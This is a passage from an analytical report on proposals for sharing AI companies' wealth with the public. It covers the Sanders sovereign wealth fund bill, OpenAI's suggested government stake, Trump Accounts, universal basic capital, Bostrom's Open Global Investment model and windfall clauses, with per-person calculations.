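A company could avoid the problem by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, because the fund would then bear half the cost. A young company with no profits and little to offer a lender would struggle to do either.

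Sanders's bill would give AI companies with other businesses 90 days to separate them from the AI business, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. The separated AI company couldn't own shares in a company outside AI, and a company with non-AI businesses couldn't own shares in it. Read literally, this would force Amazon to give up its 14.6% stake in Anthropic. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would create an entirely new regulatory regime for the industry. That objection seems fair, but the headline misstates the payment, which Sanders estimates at $1,000 a year.

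A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares and name as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners, no more than four of them from one party, from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and House, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it named could pursue these goals even when this hurt the company financially, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

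Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. It would still have to pass a law to release the money, so the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a payment.

It is also unclear where the cash for the payments would come from. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, so annual payments of 5% would total $350 billion. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell shares. Covering them from dividends alone would require AI companies to pay out about $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive the other half. Many of these companies pay small dividends or none, and some don't make a profit.

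Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a set of ideas that it calls early and exploratory. According to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, every citizen would have a stake in the fund, which could pay its returns directly to them. It could invest both in AI companies and in the wider set of companies that adopt AI. The passage leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide how to pay for the fund, and it doesn't specify the fund's size, voting rules or payout rate.

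Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI executives suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta could contribute similar stakes, but there was no sign that these companies had agreed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5% and reports that OpenAI had been discussing the idea with White House officials for more than a year. The talks were still at an early stage in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

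Sanders overstates Anthropic's position when he cites it as another supporter of a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists national funds with stakes in AI among ideas from outside researchers for a scenario of very rapid disruption, and adds that these ideas don't necessarily represent the company's own views. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends giving Americans individual investment accounts now, possibly funded in part with shares in AI companies. It names AI sovereign wealth funds only as a possible policy if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

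### Trump's statements and the Intel stake

President Trump first raised the idea of a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. His administration made little progress on it and instead bought stakes in individual companies, according to Fortune (2026). Prospect lists holdings in the chipmakers Intel and GlobalFoundries, in US Steel, and in several rare-earth mining and quantum computing companies.

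In June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing a stake in OpenAI. Trump said that a public stake "would make 'em rich" and argued that the public would like AI better if it benefited from the industry's success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake and preferred "pre-distribution", according to Tom's Hardware. Pre-distribution means giving people assets in advance instead of taxing income and paying out cash later. In these statements, neither man specified which companies would take part or how much they would give.

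The closest precedent is the US government's stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company. The money came from grants it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

At the end of 2025 Intel's shares traded at about $37, so the government's stake was worth about $16 billion. The paper gain of $7 billion came to about $21 per American. Each $10 move in the share price changes the stake's value by $4.3 billion, or about $13 per American. Any gain belongs to the Treasury, not to individuals.

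The Intel deal shows that an American government can take a large stake in a technology company and make money on it. But it is a weak precedent for the Sanders bill because Intel agreed to the deal, received money for its shares and kept control of its business.

### What the stakes would pay each person

If the government sold the shares for $42.6 billion and paid out the money once, each of 340 million Americans would get about $125. If it kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year, each person would get about $5 a year. A $7 trillion fund would pay each person about $820 a year at 4%, or about $1,030 at the bill's 5%.

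These amounts are proportional to the companies' values, which can change quickly. The table shows the amounts at other valuations. The row that combines three companies uses valuations of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. Alphabet's value, $4.3 trillion, is an estimate based on the size of Norway's holding in June.

| Public stake | Value | Per American, if paid out once | Per American each year, at 4% |
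|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $5 trillion | $250 billion | $735 | $29 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet | $354 billion | $1,040 | $42 |
| Sanders fund after a 53% fall in shares | $3.3 trillion | $9,700 | $390 |
| Sanders fund at its estimated value | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |
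| Sanders fund if AI shares double | $14 trillion | $41,200 | $1,650 |

The 53% fall comes from Norges Bank's test of how Norway's fund would cope if AI disappointed investors. Sanders's office claims that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it couldn't lose money spent on them. But it would own a half stake in the companies and so bear half of the loss, which would reduce everyone's payment.

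A 5% stake in OpenAI would not make anyone rich. To pay each American even $1,000 a year at a 4% payout, OpenAI would have to be worth $170 trillion, well above the world's annual economic output.

The Sanders fund would transfer substantial wealth to most households. Its $7 trillion comes to $20,600 per person, though people couldn't sell their part. The poorer 90% of Americans own perhaps 8 to 13% of listed American shares. If they owned the same fraction of AI companies, the tax would cost them $1,800 to $3,000 each through their shares and retirement accounts. Foreigners own about a third of listed American shares, so they would lose around $2.4 trillion. Norway's fund could lose up to half of its $62 billion holding in Nvidia. Other governments might well retaliate against American investors.

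### Which AI profits the stakes would reach

In theory, a free 5% stake in OpenAI can't leave the public worse off, but its value would depend on one company. It would pay almost nothing if competition kept AI developers' profits low, or if chipmakers, companies that adopt AI or some future start-up earned most of the money. Adding stakes in Anthropic, Google and Meta would help only if the profits went to developers.

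The Sanders bill would cover more companies than its opponents and supporters often suggest. It would include American chipmakers and data-centre owners, and new companies would join the fund as they grew. But the Treasury would find it hard to make Samsung, SK hynix or TSMC issue it half of their shares, and these three companies contributed the most to Norway's fund in the first half of 2026. The bill would also miss companies that profit by using AI. If a bank replaced most of its staff with a model it rented from OpenAI, and OpenAI faced strong competition, the bank could keep most of the savings and owe the fund nothing.

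A levy on all large companies would cover these cases. Gardels notes that Altman has suggested such a levy elsewhere. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If the fund kept all the shares it received, its fraction of every such company after n years would be

public fraction = 1 − 0.975^n

That comes to 22% after 10 years, 40% after 20 and 50% after about 27. The levy doesn't need a legal definition of an AI company, and it collects from any company that becomes valuable, whatever its industry.

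An annual levy on shareholders' stakes could cost them as much as taking half of their shares at once. Suppose shares trade at 50 times their yearly dividend. In the standard model, this means that investors require a return 2 percentage points above dividend growth. If the levy reduces each owner's fraction of the company by 2.5% every year forever, the gap rises to 4.5 points and the price falls to about 22 times the dividend. Existing shareholders would lose about 56% of the value of their shares as soon as investors believed that the levy was permanent. A lower rate, or a levy that ended once the fund reached a fixed fraction of the company, would cost them less.

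The Fulcrum also calls a single 5% contribution too small, and proposes that the Treasury sell ten-year notes every month and invest the proceeds through a permanent fund. This fund could buy any mix of shares, but the public would pay interest on the debt, whereas donated shares would cost it nothing.

### Whether the government would regulate its own companies

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) agree with Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but think public ownership would undermine them, because a government that gained from higher share prices would have reasons to weaken safety rules, tolerate less competition and encourage careless uses of AI. They point to Norway, where they believe dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy, and to American public pension funds, whose duty to earn money tends to override any wish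 to influence companies for the public good.

Norway is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Norwegian state also taxes oil profits at 78% and would depend on oil companies even if it owned no shares in them. The American government likewise already has an interest in AI profits through its corporate tax, which collects $21 of each extra $100 in taxable profit. The 5% stake in the OpenAI offer would raise the government's claim to about $25, adding little to the existing conflict of interest. The 50% stake in the Sanders bill would raise it to about $60, nearly triple the current amount.

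The bill tries to limit the problem by telling the commission to promote public safety rather than maximise the fund's value. It also makes the commission publish its votes and bars commissioners from owning AI shares or working for an AI company for five years afterwards. These rules would restrain the commissioners more than they would restrain Congress and the voters. If a safety law lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, the yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per person, and voters would complain to politicians.

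A small gift creates a different danger, because a company could use it to buy protection. Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they give up. Owners who give away 5% of a company come out ahead if the gift raises the company's value by more than about 5.3% (0.95 × 1.053 ≈ 1). For a company worth $1.25 trillion, escaping one expensive regulation could be enough. Owners who gave away 50% would need the company's value to double just to break even. A small stake gives the government little financial conflict of interest, but it could still do harm as part of a private bargain. A law requiring the same contribution from every company would leave less room for such a bargain.

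### Misuse of votes

Half the votes would be enough to block most decisions that need shareholder approval. Sanders regards this power as a main purpose of the bill because it would let the public stop companies from doing harm. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that it is dangerous to give the government so much control and also a reason never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids the commission from using the fund's money for bailouts, but a later Congress could pay for them with other money.

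A president whose party led both the House and the Senate could choose four of the seven commissioners from lists drawn up by allies, and so control the commission's votes. The commission might then press a developer to make its model's answers favour the government's opinions, or to build surveillance tools. The bill's ban on coordinating competing companies wouldn't prevent this. Publishing the votes would help, but directors can also influence a company in private.

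The government could avoid most of this risk by accepting shares without votes, or by promising to vote with the directors as it did at Intel. The public would still receive the same income, but the proposal could no longer be said to give it democratic control. Safety would then depend on ordinary regulation, which doesn't require public ownership. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, considers effective, independent managers the key issue for any such fund.

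### Whether investors would leave

Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that a 50% tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would still treat a company as American after a move if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. This might keep existing companies from leaving, but it can't stop people from founding new ones in other countries.

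Cameron objects that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually finance sovereign wealth funds. An oil field can't move, and its oil is there whether or not anyone invests, but an AI company's value depends on researchers who can leave and computers that nobody has built yet.

The $200 million revenue threshold would make things worse because some companies would turn customers away to stay below it. A company valued at 30 times its revenue would be worth $6 billion at the threshold, and the next dollar of sales would cost its owners $3 billion. A lower rate that rose gradually with size would remove this incentive and reduce the loss to investors in start-ups that might succeed.

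### Legal challenges

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Shareholders would probably argue that a law giving the Treasury half of their company is a taking. Sanders answers this objection by writing the bill as an amendment to the tax code and describing the levy as an excise tax on AI activity. Courts generally allow Congress to tax heavily without compensating anyone, but few taxes require companies to issue new shares, and even fewer come with board seats. The Hoover Institution calls the legal feasibility uncertain.

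Losing this case would defeat the purpose of the fund. If a court ordered the government to pay the market price for its $7 trillion of shares, the public would own a risky portfolio and owe an equally large debt. A cash tax on profits would be much safer legally, and a voluntary gift such as OpenAI's doesn't raise the problem.

### Taxes and a public AI model

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would use separate policies for the Sanders bill's two aims of sharing wealth and controlling AI. To share the wealth, they favour taxation, and mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use and a token tax on the output of AI models. To influence the technology, they propose an AI public option, in which governments would develop and run their own models and private companies would have to offer something better to win customers.

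Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss researchers and public servants built on public computers with properly licensed training data. They admit it doesn't seriously compete on performance with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, but rate it far ahead of them on transparency and compliance with European law.

Separating the aims makes sense, since a tax doesn't require the government to run companies. But a broad tax on capital would suit the purpose better than either tax they mention, going by Growiec and colleagues' ranking. An energy tax also gives the government a reason to want more data centres.

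A public model would spread AI's gains mainly by holding down prices, which helps customers but gives no income to someone who has lost their job. It could hold down prices cheaply for older capabilities, as open-weight models already do. Competing with the newest models would be far more expensive, since Anthropic alone has committed $900 billion to computing power and infrastructure.

### What Americans think of public stakes

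In the one detailed poll on the 50% proposal, 69% of respondents were in favour of making AI companies hand over half of their shares to a "public sovereign wealth fund" (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults, so chance alone would rarely move the result by more than about 2 or 3 points.

The question's wording could change the result much more, as Stanciuc acknowledges. A "public sovereign wealth fund" sounds like something that belongs to everyone. People might answer differently if they were told that federal officials would vote half of each company's shares, or that retirement accounts would lose some of their value. They might also prefer to tax profits, or to hold shares in their own names.

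## Giving every person shares

Universal basic capital would give every person income-earning assets, such as shares, instead of cash or in addition to it. It is meant to change who receives profits. The idea is easily confused with the "universal owner", an institution such as a large pension fund that holds a small stake in nearly every company. The theory of universal owners is about how companies behave when they all have the same investors. Universal owners don't necessarily spread profits widely, because they may hold most of their shares on behalf of rich people.

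### Universal owners and competition

The corporate governance experts Robert Monks and Nell Minow introduced the term "universal owner" in the 1990s, and James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the theory in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). A fund that holds the whole market bears the harm one company does to others, because it owns the others too. Suppose an AI developer could save $1 billion by skipping a safety test, at an expected cost of $3 billion to other listed companies (the numbers are invented). Someone who owns 1% of the developer and nothing else gains $10 million. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains the same $10 million but can expect to lose $30 million on its other shares, so it should want the developer to run the test.

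The fund might still do nothing. If persuading the developer's managers cost $25 million, the fund would spend more than the $20 million it stood to save, even though shareholders as a whole would save $2 billion. The fund also has no financial reason to count harm to people who own no shares.

The same logic could weaken competition. If one developer could gain $1 billion by cutting its prices, at a cost of $2 billion to its main rival, a fund with 1% of both would lose $10 million overall. The fund would therefore prefer high prices, which hurt customers. Economists call this problem common ownership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) cites a 2017 estimate by Fichtner and colleagues that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together controlled about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies.

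The evidence for this effect is disputed. Eldar and Van Loo cite Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), who linked common ownership of airlines to higher fares, and Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), who questioned whether that result was robust. Fund managers wouldn't have to ask for higher prices directly. Antón and colleagues (2023) argue that companies with common owners tie executives' pay less closely to performance, which gives them less reason to compete hard. Ederer and Pellegrino (2022) suggest that even if the effect is real, customers lose much more from industries being concentrated in a few companies than from common ownership.

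If universal basic capital worked through index funds, the same few managers would probably control even more votes, but the owners they represent would also change. In Eldar and Van Loo's model, managers give customers' interests more weight as customers own more of the company. Prices fall to the competitive level once customers own half, though this threshold depends on the model's assumptions. The 40% of households just below the richest tenth currently own about 11% of shares but account for roughly 66% of consumer spending, so they would gain more from lower prices than they would lose in profits. However, managers may give little weight to small shareholders.

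### The American Equity Fund

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposes an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay the fund 2.5% of their value in shares, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute both the shares and the cash to all citizens over 18.

After ten years the public would hold about 22% of each large company if nobody sold, but only about 11% if people sold half their shares as soon as they received them. Altman would let people spend what they received however they liked but forbid them to sell or borrow against future payments, so someone in debt could lose only the shares they had already received.

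Altman assumed that American companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and private land, worth about $30 trillion, would double in value within a decade, and that the tax would lower both values by 15%. The yearly revenue would then be

($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 2.5% = $3.4 trillion

That is about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults, including roughly $8,500 in shares. The assumed 15% fall in share prices looks optimistic. The standard pricing model implies that a permanent 2.5% levy could lower them by 56%, which would cut the $8,500 to about $4,400.

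The fund would receive shares in new companies as they grew, without having to buy them. This is a big advantage over giving people shares only once, because they would then have to buy a stake in any company founded later. The levy could also apply to private companies such as OpenAI. Altman suggests that those with more than $1 billion in revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years until they went public, or pay it in cash.

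The larger problem, in Altman's view, is that companies would have a reason to pay money out instead of investing it. A company that paid a $10 billion dividend would lower its market value by about that much, which would reduce its levy by $250 million a year. Companies might also move abroad, so Altman would consider how much of their revenue comes from America. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Garman (2025) that would similarly adjust each company's contribution for its domestic sales. Under that plan, a public fund would keep the companies' shares and issue everyone an equal number of "supershares" in the fund.

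### Child accounts in the United States

The United States already has a very small version of universal basic capital. A 2025 law created Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children under 18. The government pays $1,000 into the account of each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. Other children get only what their families, employers or donors contribute. The idea has some support in both parties. In 2023, two Democrats, Senator Cory Booker and Representative Ayanna Pressley, proposed giving every American child $1,000 at birth, according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026).

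Few families signed up for Trump Accounts at first. Tronco (2026) reports in *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account* that 73.4 million children were eligible, but the Treasury had processed only about 5.6 million forms before it began opening accounts automatically. Nearly 70 million children now have an account, but a parent still has to claim it before it can receive the $1,000 or contributions from family.

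In August, the American tax agency, the IRS (2026), proposed rules under which the money must go into funds that track an index of mainly American companies, don't use borrowed money and charge no more than 0.1% a year. Families generally can't withdraw anything before the year the child turns 18, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines details for Trump accounts*. After that, the account follows most of the ordinary rules for American retirement accounts.

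The balances in Trump Accounts are small. *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that total deposits had passed $9 billion by late November, or about $130 per account. American households own about $7,500 of shares for every dollar in these accounts. *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days* (Datoc, 2026) reports that 60% of personal contributions in that period were below $100.

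The value of a single contribution after a number of years is

value = contribution × (1 + return)^years

If $1,000 invested at birth earns 5% a year after inflation, it grows to about $2,400 by age 18 (1,000 × 1.05^18). The table shows how the final value changes with the return and the amount paid in, ignoring taxes and fees.

| Paid in | Yearly return after inflation | Value at 18, in today's money |
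|---|---|---|
| $130 at birth | 5% | $310 |
| $1,000 at birth | 5% | $2,400 |
| $1,000 at birth | 10% | $5,600 |
| $1,000 at birth | 20% | $26,600 |
| $20,800 at birth | 5% | $50,000 |
| $1,000 at birth and $5,000 every year | 5% | $143,000 |

If an AI boom doubled the return to 10% for 18 years, the child would still end up with less than a tenth of a $60,000 salary. To give every child $50,000 at 18 with a return of 5%, the government would have to deposit $20,800 for each at birth, or about $75 billion a year for 3.6 million babies.

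In the last row, the family contributes the legal maximum every year, and the child ends up with about 60 times as much as one who gets only the government's money. Accounts that let families add their own savings could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children. Donors can narrow it a little. Michael and Susan Dell have pledged $250 to each of up to 25 million children aged 10 and under who live outside the richest areas.

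The government's calculator gives a much higher projection, in which $1,000 could grow to $243,000 by age 55. Tronco points out that this assumes returns of more than 10% a year. At 5% after inflation, the account would reach about $14,600 in today's money.

### Compulsory pensions

Australia has built much larger balances by making employers contribute. Since 1992 they have had to pay a percentage of each worker's wages, now 12%, into an investment account called superannuation. Gardels reports in *Wages Vs. Wealth In The Coming AI Boom* that by 2023 about 15 million Australians had $2.3 trillion in these funds, or roughly $153,000 each. The funds invest in foreign shares as well as Australian ones, so members can own part of Nvidia or Samsung.

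Gardels argues that workers should seek a share of capital gains from AI instead of only bargaining over wages, and attributes part of Australia's high median wealth to superannuation. House prices probably explain much of the rest.

This system's weakness is that it depends on wages. At 12%, someone who earns $60,000 saves $7,200 a year. With a 5% return, they would have about $870,000 after 40 years of work. If AI took their job after ten years, they would have only about $91,000 at that point. People who have never had a job get no employer contributions. Economists also generally think that workers pay for much of the contribution through lower wages.

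The money is also hard to reach in an emergency, since most people can't withdraw it before 60. In 2020 Australia made an exception for people whose income had fallen during the pandemic, letting them take out up to A$20,000 each. They withdrew more than A$35 billion, many of them soon after share prices had fallen sharply.

### Other ways to pay for the shares

Eldar and Van Loo give lawmakers several options for getting shares to the poorer 90% of households. The government could buy shares for them, or demand shares for them in return for the money it puts into companies during a crisis. In 2020, the Federal Reserve put more than $1 trillion into markets. Shares are also cheaper in a crisis, but nobody can count on one happening before transformative AI arrives.

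Another option is to invest part of Social Security, the American public pension. The benefits it owes are worth $30 to $45 trillion, and they make up far more of ordinary households' wealth than of rich households'. But this is the value of promised benefits, not money the government has set aside, so it would have to borrow or divert payroll taxes to buy the shares. Banks could also convert part of people's deposits into shares unless they opted out, with insurance against losses. The poorer 90% hold about $1.5 trillion in cash and checking accounts. Investing all of it would give them only about 2% more of the shares that households hold, and they need much of this money for bills.

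Lower taxes on small investments would do little for people who can't save, as Eldar and Van Loo acknowledge.

They also consider donations, and want the recipients or an intermediary to choose the shares so that donors can't push up the price of a company they own. Trump Accounts show why this matters. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, will give two SpaceX shares to every active account. *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) reports that parents generally can't refuse these shares or sell them for years. A free share can't make a child poorer, but it could easily make one company the largest holding in an account with $130 in an index fund.

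### Open Global Investment

Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the risks of AI, focuses mainly on who should own and control the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most tasks. Under his Open Global Investment model, people and governments anywhere could buy shares in these companies. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or single them out for punitive taxes. Any one foreign country's stake might be capped, for example at 20%.

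Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to their claims on profits. In Bostrom's example, everyone can buy shares with one vote each, citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can buy shares with ten, and founders and other key parties hold shares with 1,000. If the public owned a billion one-vote shares, a founder with a million 1,000-vote shares would have as many votes as the public but only 0.1% as much claim on profits.

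Under Bostrom's plan people have to pay for their shares, so it is not universal basic capital. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. He argues that the plan would still be more equal than an American state project. If all Americans owned equal parts of such a project and nobody else owned any, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it. That gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, compared with the 0.90 to 0.92 that Bostrom estimates for stock ownership worldwide.

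The comparison leaves out what people pay for their stakes. An American with no savings would receive a free stake in the state project but nothing under Bostrom's Open Global Investment plan. Foreigners with savings would do better under Bostrom's plan, since the state project would exclude them.

The promise not to impose special taxes could also hinder redistribution. It would probably rule out the Sanders bill, and perhaps Altman's levy if only AI companies paid it. Bostrom expects governments to spread some of the gains through ordinary taxes on profits, dividends and capital gains.

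When Bostrom wrote the paper in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Since SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares, the world has moved closer to his model, but without the safeguards he would add.

### Whether broad accounts would capture AI's gains

The designs differ in more than the amount of money they provide.

| Design | What people own | Who pays | When owners can sell | Who votes | Who misses out |
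|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund | Shares in large companies | Existing shareholders; landowners pay the cash part | As soon as they receive the shares | Unspecified while the fund holds them | Children and non-citizens |
| Trump Accounts | Funds of mainly American shares | Government, families, employers and donors | From the year they turn 18 | Mostly fund managers | Adults; most children get no $1,000 |
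| Australian pensions | A mix of shares and other assets | Employers, partly through lower wages | Usually from 60 | Mostly pension funds | People without wages |
| Eldar and Van Loo's options | Shares in many listed companies | Donors, government or savers | Depends on the option | Owners, perhaps with the help of software | People without savings, if it relies on tax breaks |
| Open Global Investment | Shares in AI developers | The buyers | At any time | Shareholders, some with extra votes | People too poor to buy |

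An index account removes the need to pick winners but misses the gains made before a company joins the index. A child whose account tracks the S&P 500 can't own Anthropic directly until November 2027 at the earliest, and owns OpenAI only indirectly, through companies such as Microsoft. Trump Accounts also largely exclude foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC, which earned some of the largest gains for Norway's fund in early 2026.

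Small balances are a much bigger problem than either of these. Bostrom discusses an argument that they might not matter. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger and share prices kept pace, $1,000 in an account would become $1 million, and even a tiny stake would cover anything a person needed. But this would only work if shareholders kept the profits and if land and other scarce goods didn't rise in price just as fast. Bostrom doubts that such a distant prospect would comfort people much. It also wouldn't help someone who lost their job before the growth arrived.

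Someone given shares might have to sell them during a crash. If a $20,000 account lost 53%, as Norges Bank's test suggests shares could, an owner who sold everything would have $9,400 to live on and no stake in any recovery. Growiec and colleagues argue that people shouldn't be able to transfer universal basic capital or accumulate more of it, because otherwise the policy would stop reducing income inequality. A ban on selling keeps ownership equal, but it also prevents people from using their savings when they badly need the money.

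### Personal shares, a collective fund or cash

People who can't sell their shares can spend only the dividends. At a typical yield of 1.5%, $20,000 of shares pays $300 a year. A collective fund with the same $20,000 per person could sell a little each year and pay out 4%, or $800, because most of the return on shares comes from rising prices. Personal accounts could match this only if their rules let owners sell a small fraction every year.

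A collective fund also includes everyone automatically. A baby born in 2040 could receive the same payment as everyone else. Personal accounts need new money for each child, and Congress has so far promised the $1,000 only for births through 2028. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* adds that a large public fund could help the government borrow, though this would also expose public services to a fall in share prices.

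Politicians would find it harder to take back money held in personal accounts. Alaska's governor could halve the dividend because residents had no legal right to a fixed amount, but a government that emptied millions of named accounts would be taking people's property. Personal accounts also needn't give one public body control of a company, although in practice fund managers would cast most of the votes.

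The third choice is to tax capital and pay everyone in cash. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, equal payments don't narrow the gap between rich and poor by themselves, so the result depends on who pays the tax. A tax on capital can produce the same spread of incomes as universal basic capital, but only if the payments keep up with profits. Suppose the average income is $80,000 and everyone receives $10,000. If the economy grows 10% a year, a fixed payment shrinks from 12.5% of average income to under 2% after 20 years. A law could prevent this by tying the payment to capital income.

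Owners might also move their capital abroad to avoid either policy. Universal basic capital might drive out less capital if it let the government avoid very high capital taxes, but a compulsory levy of shares gives owners much the same reason to leave. Growiec and colleagues cite research by Benzell and Ye (2024) suggesting that both policies would work better if countries coordinated.

Cash can reach people sooner than shares. A 45-year-old who loses their job to AI in 2028 could receive cash that same year, while a child born in 2028 would wait until 2046 for about $2,400.

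## Company commitments to share a windfall

A windfall clause commits a company to giving the public a set part of its profits if they become extremely large. Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) worked out how it could operate as a contract. An AI company would sign it with a charity or trust while huge profits were still unlikely. The clause wouldn't need a new law, and the money could go to people in any country, whereas governments spend most of their tax revenue at home.

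### How much a company would pay

The payment depends on the company's yearly profit before tax as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues give this schedule only as an illustration.

| Profit as a share of world product | Part of the profit in this range that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
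| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its range. A company that earned 2% of world product would pay

0 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.209% of world product

or about 10% of its profit. If world product is $110 trillion, the company would earn $2.2 trillion and give away about $230 billion, which is $28 for each person in the world.

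The 1% rate would raise little money, but it would give the company and the charity practice before the sums became large. A company that had paid for years would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

Today's profits are far below 1% of world product, or about $1.1 trillion, where the 20% rate starts. Alphabet made about $132 billion after tax in 2025, among the largest profits of any company. Its pre-tax profit was around 0.15% of world product, so it would owe roughly half a billion dollars. That profit would have to rise about sevenfold to reach the 20% rate. In 2018 Apple earned only 0.06% of world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues found that only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1%.

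*The Intelligence Dividend* (2026) proposes a similar clause that would start when profit reached 0.25% of world product, or about $275 billion, and take 25% of profit above 1%. Anthropic would owe nothing even at this lower threshold, since it was still unprofitable when it listed.

### Why a company might sign early

A company that signed a commitment to share a windfall would benefit immediately and pay later, if at all. Customers might think better of it, and researchers who care about its social effects might be more willing to work there. Governments might also be less inclined to seize its profits. In 1946 a Belgian mining company that had made a fortune from uranium offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare, because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor refused the money to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

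O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing would cost a company $649 million in today's terms if it had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. The estimate discounts future payments by 10% a year, and is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

That calculation was plausible in 2020, but the leading developers are now much closer to such profits. If the chance of earning them were 10% and the payments began in ten years, the same method would give $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this problem and described the project as time-sensitive, since a company that already expects a windfall has much less reason to promise to share it.

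### Whether directors may agree

Directors must act in the company's interest, so shareholders might sue them for giving its money away. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Courts there usually defer to directors who have a plausible business reason for a gift, but the gift must be reasonable in size. The courts use the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In one case they let a company's gift to a museum stand although one side valued it at 15 to 17% of the company's net income.

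A company with profits equal to 5% of world product would give away about 16% of them under the illustrative schedule. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signed it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth. Shareholders would also generally have only three years to sue after the company signed.

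This argument seems convincing for a small company with little chance of a windfall. It is weaker for a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars. They value it that highly because they expect enormous profits, so the expected cost of the promise is also large. Such a company would be safer asking its shareholders to vote on the promise.

### Enforcement and avoidance

The charity or trust that signed the contract could sue if the company didn't pay, and as a single recipient it would have far more reason to do so than billions of people with a few dollars each at stake. But the company would have an even stronger reason to fight. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike, an AI researcher, argues that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. That figure is too high, because the payment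 under the illustrative schedule would be about $2 trillion at today's world product, but even $2 trillion would fund a very large legal defense.

The company could try to avoid paying in several ways:

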